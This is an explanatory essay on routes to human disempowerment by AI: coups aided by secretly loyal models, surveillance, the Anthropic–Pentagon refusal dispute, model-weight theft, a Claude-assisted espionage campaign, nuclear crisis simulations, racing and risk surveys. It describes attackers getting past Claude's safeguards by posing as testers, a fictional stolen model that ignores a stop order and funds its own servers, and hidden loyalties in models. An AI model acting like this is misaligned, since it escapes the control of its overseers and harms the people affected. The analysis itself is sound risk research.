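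An elected leader probably has the easiest start, because a president already has legal authority over ministries and the army. The remaining obstacles are courts, legislators and elections. A general has weapons but little claim to rule, and needs other officers to join in or stand aside. Autonomous weapons would help a general only if their command system let one person give the orders.

The head of an AI company has no army or legal authority, and building an army in secret would be very hard because people would notice a factory full of armed drones. But the company's models might run inside ministries, banks and military bases, where models secretly loyal to the executive could help with a takeover. An alliance with a president might be easier than acting alone. The executive could give the president exclusive access to the company's best model, and the president could protect the company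 from regulators and competitors.

### From an election to lasting rule

The table follows an imaginary president who starts with a fair election victory.

| | What the president does | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** | Replaces 40,000 officials with AI that takes instructions from the president's office | Legislators could refuse the money or require the AI to follow the law |
| **Year 2** | Has the AI find small errors in most people's tax returns, then prosecutes only judges, journalists and rivals | Courts could dismiss the cases, and remaining officials could leak the list |
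| **Year 3** | Replaces most riot police with machines under a single command | Legislators or generals could insist that several people approve any use of force |
| **Year 4** | Loses an election, alleges fraud and has the machines surround parliament | Human soldiers, striking workers, or the machines themselves if developers trained them to refuse |
| **Year 10** | Holds no elections and controls the only systems that can run the state | Perhaps only foreign powers or people close to the president |

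The president has a respectable excuse for everything in the first three years. AI officials are cheaper, the tax errors are real, and machines don't get hurt in riots. Stopping the president would be easiest in Year 1, but that is also when it would be hardest to prove that anything was wrong.

South Korea came close to the events of Year 4 with human soldiers instead of machines. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the parliament. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the legislators out, which he denied. The soldiers held back, some legislators climbed over fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration they voted to end martial law. Machines that followed such an order would probably have prevented the vote. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

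### Does AI surveillance prevent protest?

Surveillance could help a ruler long before Year 4 by making it riskier to organise opposition. Much of the best evidence comes from China, where local police bought large amounts of facial-recognition software in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared these purchases with unrest in each prefecture, an administrative area below a province. Their data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

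They found that police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an increase in unrest. It would therefore be misleading simply to compare places that have a lot of it with places that have little, just as houses with burglar alarms may suffer more burglaries because nervous people live in dangerous streets. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. Protests are more likely in some conditions than in others, and police can't choose the weather. Roughly, they found that

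effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI

AI here means the amount of facial recognition the police already had, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount and 0.69, about a quarter lower, in one with a standard deviation more. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

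AI purchases by other government departments had no clear effect on unrest either, which makes it less likely that the result arose because well-run local governments both buy more technology and have fewer protests. However, police still chose where to buy the software, so some other difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. The unrest data also come from news reports, which censors can suppress, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats. Preventing a few protests in good weather is also much easier than preventing a revolution, and Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

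A year after buying the software, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Fewer officers would then be in a position to refuse to use force against a crowd. Companies that won police contracts after unrest also released about 49% more software within two years, for commercial customers as well as the government. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes a cycle in which repression funds better technology, which strengthens the regime.

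Protesters can still succeed under heavy surveillance. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Police later traced some of the participants, partly through their phones, and this may have made them less willing to protest again.

### Who decides what military AI refuses to do?

AI systems that replace soldiers could refuse orders as soldiers can, if developers build in that ability. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense went to court over whether a company may build it in.

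Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in February he and President Trump accused it of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk.

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. The Pentagon argued that commanders had to be able to rely on the software to perform a lawful task when they needed it. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a PJ Media commentary on the case, says court records describe Claude refusing some requests that involved classified documents, threat assessments and intercepted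 messages about violence.

Two courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which rest on different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled one designation unlawful under a statute about adversaries who might sabotage government systems. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That designation rests on a broader statute, which covers anyone able to disrupt or manipulate the technology. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block national security work, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered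 them irrelevant. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

By late September the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling did not bar other parts of the government from using Claude. The California decision still stood, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

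The Pentagon has a reasonable objection to letting a private company veto lawful missions, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A company that can make its model refuse missions could also give it a hidden loyalty. But allowing "all lawful uses" would be weak protection against the imaginary president, who could do a great deal lawfully in the first three years. If Anthropic refused, the government might also buy a competitor's model instead. The courts did not have to settle these questions, because they were deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier.

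### Has humanity lost its agency if a few people keep theirs?

If 100 people ran the world with obedient machines, humanity would arguably have lost its agency, even though those 100 could still set goals and change how things were run. About eight billion others could not, and it might matter little to them whether a person or a program had rejected their appeal.

People may have better prospects under a human ruler than under an AI economy that nobody controls, because a ruler needs clean air and water and might have a change of heart. When Francisco Franco died in 1975, King Juan Carlos inherited much of the dictator's power in Spain and helped to restore elections. But a human ruler can also be cruel or vengeful, while an indifferent machine would have no reason to make anybody suffer on purpose. AI could also prevent a successor like Juan Carlos from changing course, if the dead ruler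 had left behind machines that enforced his wishes.

### Could the ruler trust his own machines?

A ruler who no longer depends on people would depend on AI instead. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power, because the leader would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it.

Medieval Egypt had a similar problem with human soldiers. Its sultans bought enslaved boys from distant countries and trained them as soldiers, called mamluks. They seemed especially loyal because they had no local families or allies. In 1250 a group of mamluks killed the new sultan, and mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. A ruler protected only by AI systems would find them just as hard to remove, even if they never wanted power as the mamluks did.

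He could hire experts to inspect the machines, but he would again depend on people who could refuse or build their own loyalties into them. He could have one AI system check another, but the two might share a fault, especially if one had helped train the other. Removing human checks on himself would also leave fewer people to tell him that his systems were failing.

He could also lose his influence even if every AI system obeyed him. During China's Great Leap Forward in the late 1950s, officials reported enormous harvests to please their superiors, the state collected grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. AI could give a ruler more accurate figures by counting crops in satellite images. But if he kept rewarding the reports he liked, his systems might learn to produce flattering ones, as OpenAI's early summariser learned to satisfy hurried raters. He would still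 give orders, but he would base them on those reports.

A ruler who used AI to take power could keep it for a very long time if the AI really obeyed him. Otherwise, he could end up as powerless as his subjects. He might not be able to tell whether the AI would obey him until he gave an order that conflicted with its goals.

### Rivals, courts and strikes

A would-be ruler's opponents would have AI too. Journalists could use it to detect selective prosecutions, and foreign governments could use it to build rival forces. At present this is a strong objection to the idea that one group could have exclusive access to powerful AI, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. But Davidson and his co-authors worry about a time when AI speeds up AI research. If research became ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Equal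 access to AI would also not give opponents equal force, because an opposition party with the same model as the president would still have no armed drones.

Institutions can adapt as well, and South Korea's parliament and soldiers showed that they can do so quickly. But they already had clear rules, because the constitution allowed legislators to end martial law by a majority vote. American courts took about six months to issue their first ruling on Anthropic's designation that still stands. A country with no rules about who may command armed machines could hardly write them during a coup.

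An obedient army may not be enough to govern a country if civilians refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor of Germany. The army's leaders declined to fight the rebels, and the elected government fled. But millions of workers went on strike, many civil servants refused to cooperate, and the central bank would not give Kapp money. He gave up after four days. A ruler with loyal drones would face much the same trouble today, because people still run the power stations, hospitals and farms. This protection against a dictator would weaken as companies automated those jobs, even if they did so only to save money.

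## How could rogue states and military rivalry bring it about?

Soldiers, judges and strikers can restrain a government at home, but they have less influence over what it does to other countries. A government might steal a powerful AI model and run it without safeguards. It might put AI in charge of weapons to react faster than an enemy, or skip safety tests because it fears a rival will finish first. The label "rogue state" is a poor guide to which governments would be this reckless.

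### What makes a state "rogue"?

The term "rogue state" is mostly American. President Ronald Reagan spoke of "outlaw states" in 1985, and in 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, named Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as rogue states. Clinton's government switched to "states of concern" in 2000, but American politicians soon went back to the old term.

Critics say the term "rogue state" means little more than "hostile to the United States". The linguist Noam Chomsky considers it useful propaganda and has called the United States itself a rogue state. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has used the term for Syria and Armenia.

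With AI, rogue behaviour means acquiring powerful systems while ignoring safeguards or other people's safety. A rich democracy that dropped its safety tests to beat a rival would be doing this, even if nobody called it a rogue state.

### Stealing a model

In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, copied secret designs for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Pakistan used the designs to build a bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His customers still had to build and run the centrifuges, which takes years. A thief who copied an AI model's weights would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

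Stealing a model's weights would save the thief the cost of training it, as RAND (2024) explains in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). RAND drew on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts to compile 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, including password guessing, bribery, getting a spy hired and an armed break-in. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

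RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The wording here follows *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs |
| **SL2** | Professionals making a moderate effort or looking for any easy target |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| **SL4** | Most standard operations by the most capable states |
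| **SL5** | Most of those states' top-priority operations |

Developers do not publish their security level, so outsiders can only estimate it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on a standard for SL5, gave a slightly lower estimate in the talk *Security*. She said most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and a few had perhaps begun on SL4. On either estimate, a determined state could probably steal a leading model.

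The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It aims to make SL5 achievable for developers by 2028 or 2029. The most sensitive models would sit on a network with no outside connection, behind hardware that limits how fast data can leave. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need six months at one megabit per second, which gives guards much more time to notice. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out foreign spies, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an enemy has tampered with.

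Williams and Freund note that Anthropic now treats even SL4 as something for the whole industry to adopt rather than as its own promise. The company has also started what it calls "moonshot" security research projects.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But in 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online within about a week of Meta giving researchers access to them. Smaller lapses are common. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model through a contractor in April 2026. They could use the model, which is not the same as having a copy. RAND found that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, so a skilled state thief might go unnoticed.

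### Copying without stealing

Copying a model's abilities by training on its answers, known as distillation, is cheaper than stealing its weights. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China rejects such accusations and has threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article adds that developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, a practice that is hard to stop.

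Know-how can also leak, even under the strictest limits on data leaving a building. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an engineer can give away some research ideas in a short conversation.

Theft or copying of a model would not by itself take away people's agency, and could even protect some of it, since a stolen copy would end the exclusive access that a small group needs for a coup. But the model's developer would have no more control over the copy than over an open-weight model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could also wipe out years of technological advantage and make a race worse. A government that had counted on a two-year lead to test its systems carefully might then feel that it had no time to test them.

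### The 2025 espionage campaign

Spies can also use a model without owning a copy. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

The attackers pretended to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Anthropic did not explain how it measured AI's share, but if the percentages refer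 to working time, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets.

Claude also made mistakes. It sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims.

Several security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published its evidence for blaming China, or the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers. The group mostly used well-known hacking tools, which defenders can already detect. Anthropic also had to correct its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, when it had made thousands in total, often several per second. And Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits when people fear AI attacks. However, Anthropic was admitting that spies had misused its own product, and the criminal cases of 2026 make the basic story more plausible.

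### When there is no time to ask a person

Armies have a stronger reason than companies to remove human checks, because a slow decision can get people killed. If 60 drones will reach a base in two minutes, an officer who needs ten seconds to decide whether each one is hostile can judge only 12 of them. The base could employ more officers, but an AI system would be cheaper and could run continuously. Jamming gives armies another reason to remove human checks, because it can cut drones off from their pilots. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can steer themselves to a target after losing contact.

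Human approval can also become a formality. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing each bombing target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database and that analysts examined every target independently.

AI is also moving closer to nuclear decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme that uses AI to help commanders interpret information from across the armed forces, and that aims to connect with the systems that control nuclear weapons. This doesn't mean that AI would decide to launch them. American policy in 2022 required a person to take part in every critical step, but that person would increasingly rely on an AI system's summary of what is happening.

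### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. The software gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

Petrov reported a malfunction. He thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. Ground radar later showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radar, so nobody knows how close the world came to war.

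His scepticism was good statistics. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance of an attack on any given day. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Then

chance that an alarm is real = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

An AI system could do the same calculation, and a modern one might have recognised the sunlight. People also make terrible mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly shown the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

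The best argument for keeping people involved is that designers can't anticipate every fault. Petrov doubted the machine for a reason nobody had programmed into it. He also had time, because a missile from America takes about half an hour to arrive. If he had had only five minutes, his superiors might have wanted a system that responded automatically.

If both sides had such systems, the systems could react to each other as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash, but there would be no exchange to pause them. Neither side could safely switch off its system unless the other did too, so people might lose control of military decisions even without a war.

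### Language models in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Three models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

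The table shows how often each model reached at least a given level.

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear warnings or displays** | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| **Use of tactical nuclear weapons** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threat of strategic nuclear strikes** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **All-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above tactical use, so the second row may include games in which a model only made threats. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. A widely quoted figure of 95% refers to games in which both sides made nuclear signals, not games in which they used the weapons.

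Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It reached the tactical level in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out, so an opponent that had learned to expect restraint would have badly misjudged it.

No model made a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting position. President Kennedy, by contrast, helped end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. An AI adviser might never recommend such a concession to a leader who relied on it.

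Still, 21 games are very few, and newer models may behave differently. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might explain some of the change. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game to win, since no real person would die. No people played the same games, so the study can't show that humans would have been more careful.

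Other experiments had broadly similar results. Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Fujimoto and Benz describe another study from that year, in which all five models tested tended to escalate, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. These studies are a good reason not to let such models make military decisions, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a real army's AI would start a war.

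### Racing out of fear

The United States and China could both cut safeguards even if neither wanted to attack the other. Suppose a government can spend a year on tests that reduce its chance of losing control of a new AI system from 10% to 2%. It counts losing control as a loss of 100 and being overtaken by its rival as a loss of 50. If q is the chance that the rival overtakes it during that year, then

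expected loss with testing = 2(1 − q) + 50q

Without testing, the expected loss is 10, so skipping the tests looks better once q is above one in six. The government could therefore prefer to skip them even if it thinks its rival probably won't win. When the rival sees the government skip its tests, it has more reason to drop its own.

The conclusion changes if the technology is more dangerous. If skipping the tests meant a 60% chance of losing control, the government should test even if it were certain to be overtaken. This is close to Aguirre's view that AI itself would win the race. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how large this risk is.

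Governments can also misjudge their rivals. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It turned out to have only a handful, but the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, has said of the American lead over China that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* agrees that Chinese models are only about six months behind. But it also estimates that the United States has 16 times as much computing power for AI, and argues that China could not keep up without American help. If so, the United States has more room to slow down than Sacks suggests.

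Some safeguards survive military rivalry. During the Cold War, the United States fitted electronic locks to many of its nuclear weapons because it had nothing to gain from weapons that the wrong person could fire. Generals would presumably also want AI that could not turn on its own side. Rivalry is most likely to weaken safeguards that take a long time or make a system less capable.

### Deterrence by sabotage

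In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that fear could restrain an AI race as well as drive it. A country close to superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to stop it.

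Rival states could begin by spying, then secretly interfere with the training of a model. If that failed, they could attack a data centre's power supply or bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter countries from bidding for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the situation of the great powers, but that governments should make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack.

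Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a bid for superintelligence might look like an ordinary training run, so a country might attack too late or attack a harmless project by mistake. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that sabotage is also much less certain to succeed than nuclear retaliation. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded his nuclear programme in secret.

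The threat of sabotage also conflicts with protecting models from theft. A laboratory that met SL5 would be hard to spy on or quietly sabotage. Its rivals would know less about what it was doing and might be able to stop it only by bombing. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A government may hesitate to spend $100 billion on a project that a rival has a fair chance of wrecking. Countries also have an incentive to sabotage each other whether or not anyone approves of the idea. That incentive is a good reason to discuss the danger openly, but a weaker reason to rely on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace.

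### Are weak states or leading powers more dangerous?

Weaker states can do harm. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in 2025. North Koreans have also used false identities to get remote jobs at foreign technology companies, a method on RAND's list. An isolated government might take risks that others would not, or sell a stolen model to anyone who paid.

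A weak state would struggle to run a stolen model on the scale of a leading developer, because it lacks the chips. It could use one copy to design a weapon or attack a power grid, but it could hardly put AI in charge of most of the world's economy and armies. An attack might still frighten stronger countries into handing more decisions to AI.

The leading powers are therefore probably the greater danger to humanity's agency as a whole. They have most of the computing power, the largest armies and the companies closest to building more capable systems. They also set the pace that other countries feel they must match. A leading power could behave recklessly while its citizens and allies believed it was keeping them safe, whereas a weak state would have to defy much of the world to do so.

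## How do the routes combine, and how likely do experts think the outcome is?

Competition, error, misuse and AI systems' own behaviour can each make the next more likely. In one fictional example, two companies race to release a more capable AI agent. One hears that its rival is nearly ready and cuts its security tests from six months to six weeks. The longer tests would have caught an engineer's mistake that lets an outside contractor open the folder holding the model's weights. A criminal gang buys the contractor's password and copies the weights. It removes the safeguards, tells the model to extort money from hospitals, and keeps the copies that best survive attempts to shut them down. One copy starts paying for its own servers with ransom money and carries on after the gang orders it to stop.

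| Link | Cause | What could still happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| **The company shortens its tests** | Competition | A company with no rivals could build a hidden loyalty into its models |
| **The engineer leaves the folder open** | Error | The gang could bribe an employee for the weights |
| **The gang steals the model** | Misuse | The company's own agents could escape from a test |
| **The copy ignores the order to stop** | AI autonomy | Companies could keep delegating to obedient AI until people could not take decisions back |

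Suppose there is a 50% chance in a given year that rivalry shortens the tests, a 20% chance that an error then exposes the weights, a 10% chance that a gang takes them, and a 10% chance that the model escapes the gang. The whole chain then has a chance of

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Removing any link would bring the risk from this route to zero. But if all the other routes together add 0.9% a year, the total falls only from about 1% to 0.9%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point without numbers, and adds that several routes may share a weakness. Rivalry is probably one such weakness, since it also encourages companies and armies to drop human review.

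The chain ends with a system outside anyone's control, but humans wouldn't yet have permanently lost their agency. Defenders could still find and delete the copies, unless hospitals and power companies had come to depend on AI systems that the copies had taken over. Weaker versions of some steps have happened separately, such as the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the escape of OpenAI's agents, but nobody has seen the whole sequence.

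### Would a superhuman AI escape anyone who built it?

All four links in the chain were necessary, so it makes little sense to ask which one was the main cause. A more useful question is which danger would remain if people dealt with the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, think the AI itself would remain dangerous whoever built it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises part of the case they make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The full argument runs roughly like this:

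1. AI can become far more capable than people, because nothing makes progress stop at the human level.
2. Developers grow AI systems through training and do not design them piece by piece, so they can't inspect a system's plans.
3. The goals that developers specify in training won't be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself.
4. A system with other goals would use resources that people need to live, and would be able to defeat anyone who tried to stop it.

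If this is right, a careful company, a dictator and a criminal gang that built the same machine would all lose control of it, and their intentions would make no difference once it was built. Soares means extinction literally, and told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he considers it the most likely outcome.

GPT-2's flipped sign already showed that training can produce the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that developers couldn't notice and correct those goals in time. The exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective is some evidence against this, though a much more capable system might hide its aims better.

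They also have to show that superior intelligence would be enough to overcome physical obstacles. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a virus depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced piece can ruin everything. Soares suggests an AI could use an automated laboratory, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests it could trick a scientist into doing the work. Either approach might eventually succeed, but experiments take time and failed ones leave traces, so people might get a chance to intervene.

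Heidy Khlaaf, the scientist who criticised Anthropic's safety policy, objects that a claim is scientific only if evidence could disprove it. Nobody can safely test whether a superhuman AI would kill everyone, but researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether a model that trains its successor keeps the goals it was given. If models kept passing such tests as they became more capable, Yudkowsky and Soares's third claim would look weaker.

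### The case for worrying about people first

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that companies can control superintelligent AI, but says that if they do, they will have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history" (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). Solving the control problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would therefore make a dictator's job easier, because the machines would obey.

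People who consider misuse the biggest risk have to show that AI will be obedient enough to help someone take power, and that soldiers, strikers and rival countries couldn't stop whoever commands it. If they are mainly worried about terrorists, they have to explain why the damage would be permanent. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people can control systems more intelligent than themselves. Gradual delegation to AI could disempower people whether or not they can control it.

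Surveys suggest that many experts worry more about what people will do with AI:

- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power, with 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so there was no consensus.
- The research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers in December 2024 about the next thirty years. Between 69% and 72% had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and a similar share about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. Only 46% felt the same about a powerful AI with the wrong goals, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).
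- Most of the 103 researchers whom Cybernews polled in October 2026 saw the main risks in how people might use AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But nearly two-thirds also found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years.

These answers don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because they measure concern rather than probability. The AI Impacts respondents worried most about false information (83%), but presumably hardly any of them expected fake videos to cause human extinction. Someone could also expect criminals to do more harm over the next five years and AI itself to be the greater danger after that.

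### What AI researchers said

AI Impacts also asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question in 2023. The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

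The next edition appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about a tenth replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a blog post by the commentator Hanania.

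The doubled median probably exaggerates how much opinion changed. The mean rose by only about two points, and people tend to choose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% straight to 10%. Wording had just as large an effect in 2023. AI Impacts asked a separate group how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to come from loss of control than from AI advances in general.

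About nine-tenths of the researchers invited didn't respond, and it's also hard to know what they think. About 51% of respondents gave this outcome at least a 10% chance. If the nonrespondents were half as likely to do so, the figure for everyone invited would be about 28%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. But the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to, so the bias could go either way.

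People with a special interest in the subject can give very different answers. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, attendees gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), though the organisers had changed the question slightly.

### What forecasters said

The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, people who have an excellent record of predicting world events. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

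The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 about the risk of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI were still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI could by then match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical work. In the second case, the median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

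The panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought this was 62% likely by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Error therefore ranks higher in these forecasts than in surveys of what people worry about.

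The Forecasting Research Institute has also studied why forecasters disagree. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people discussed the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither group moved much. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics may therefore be more confident that any catastrophe is a long way off than that AI is safe.

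### Why the 10% figures don't agree with each other

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at over 10%. His figure, the researchers' median and the forecasters' higher estimate describe different events, although the numbers seem to match.

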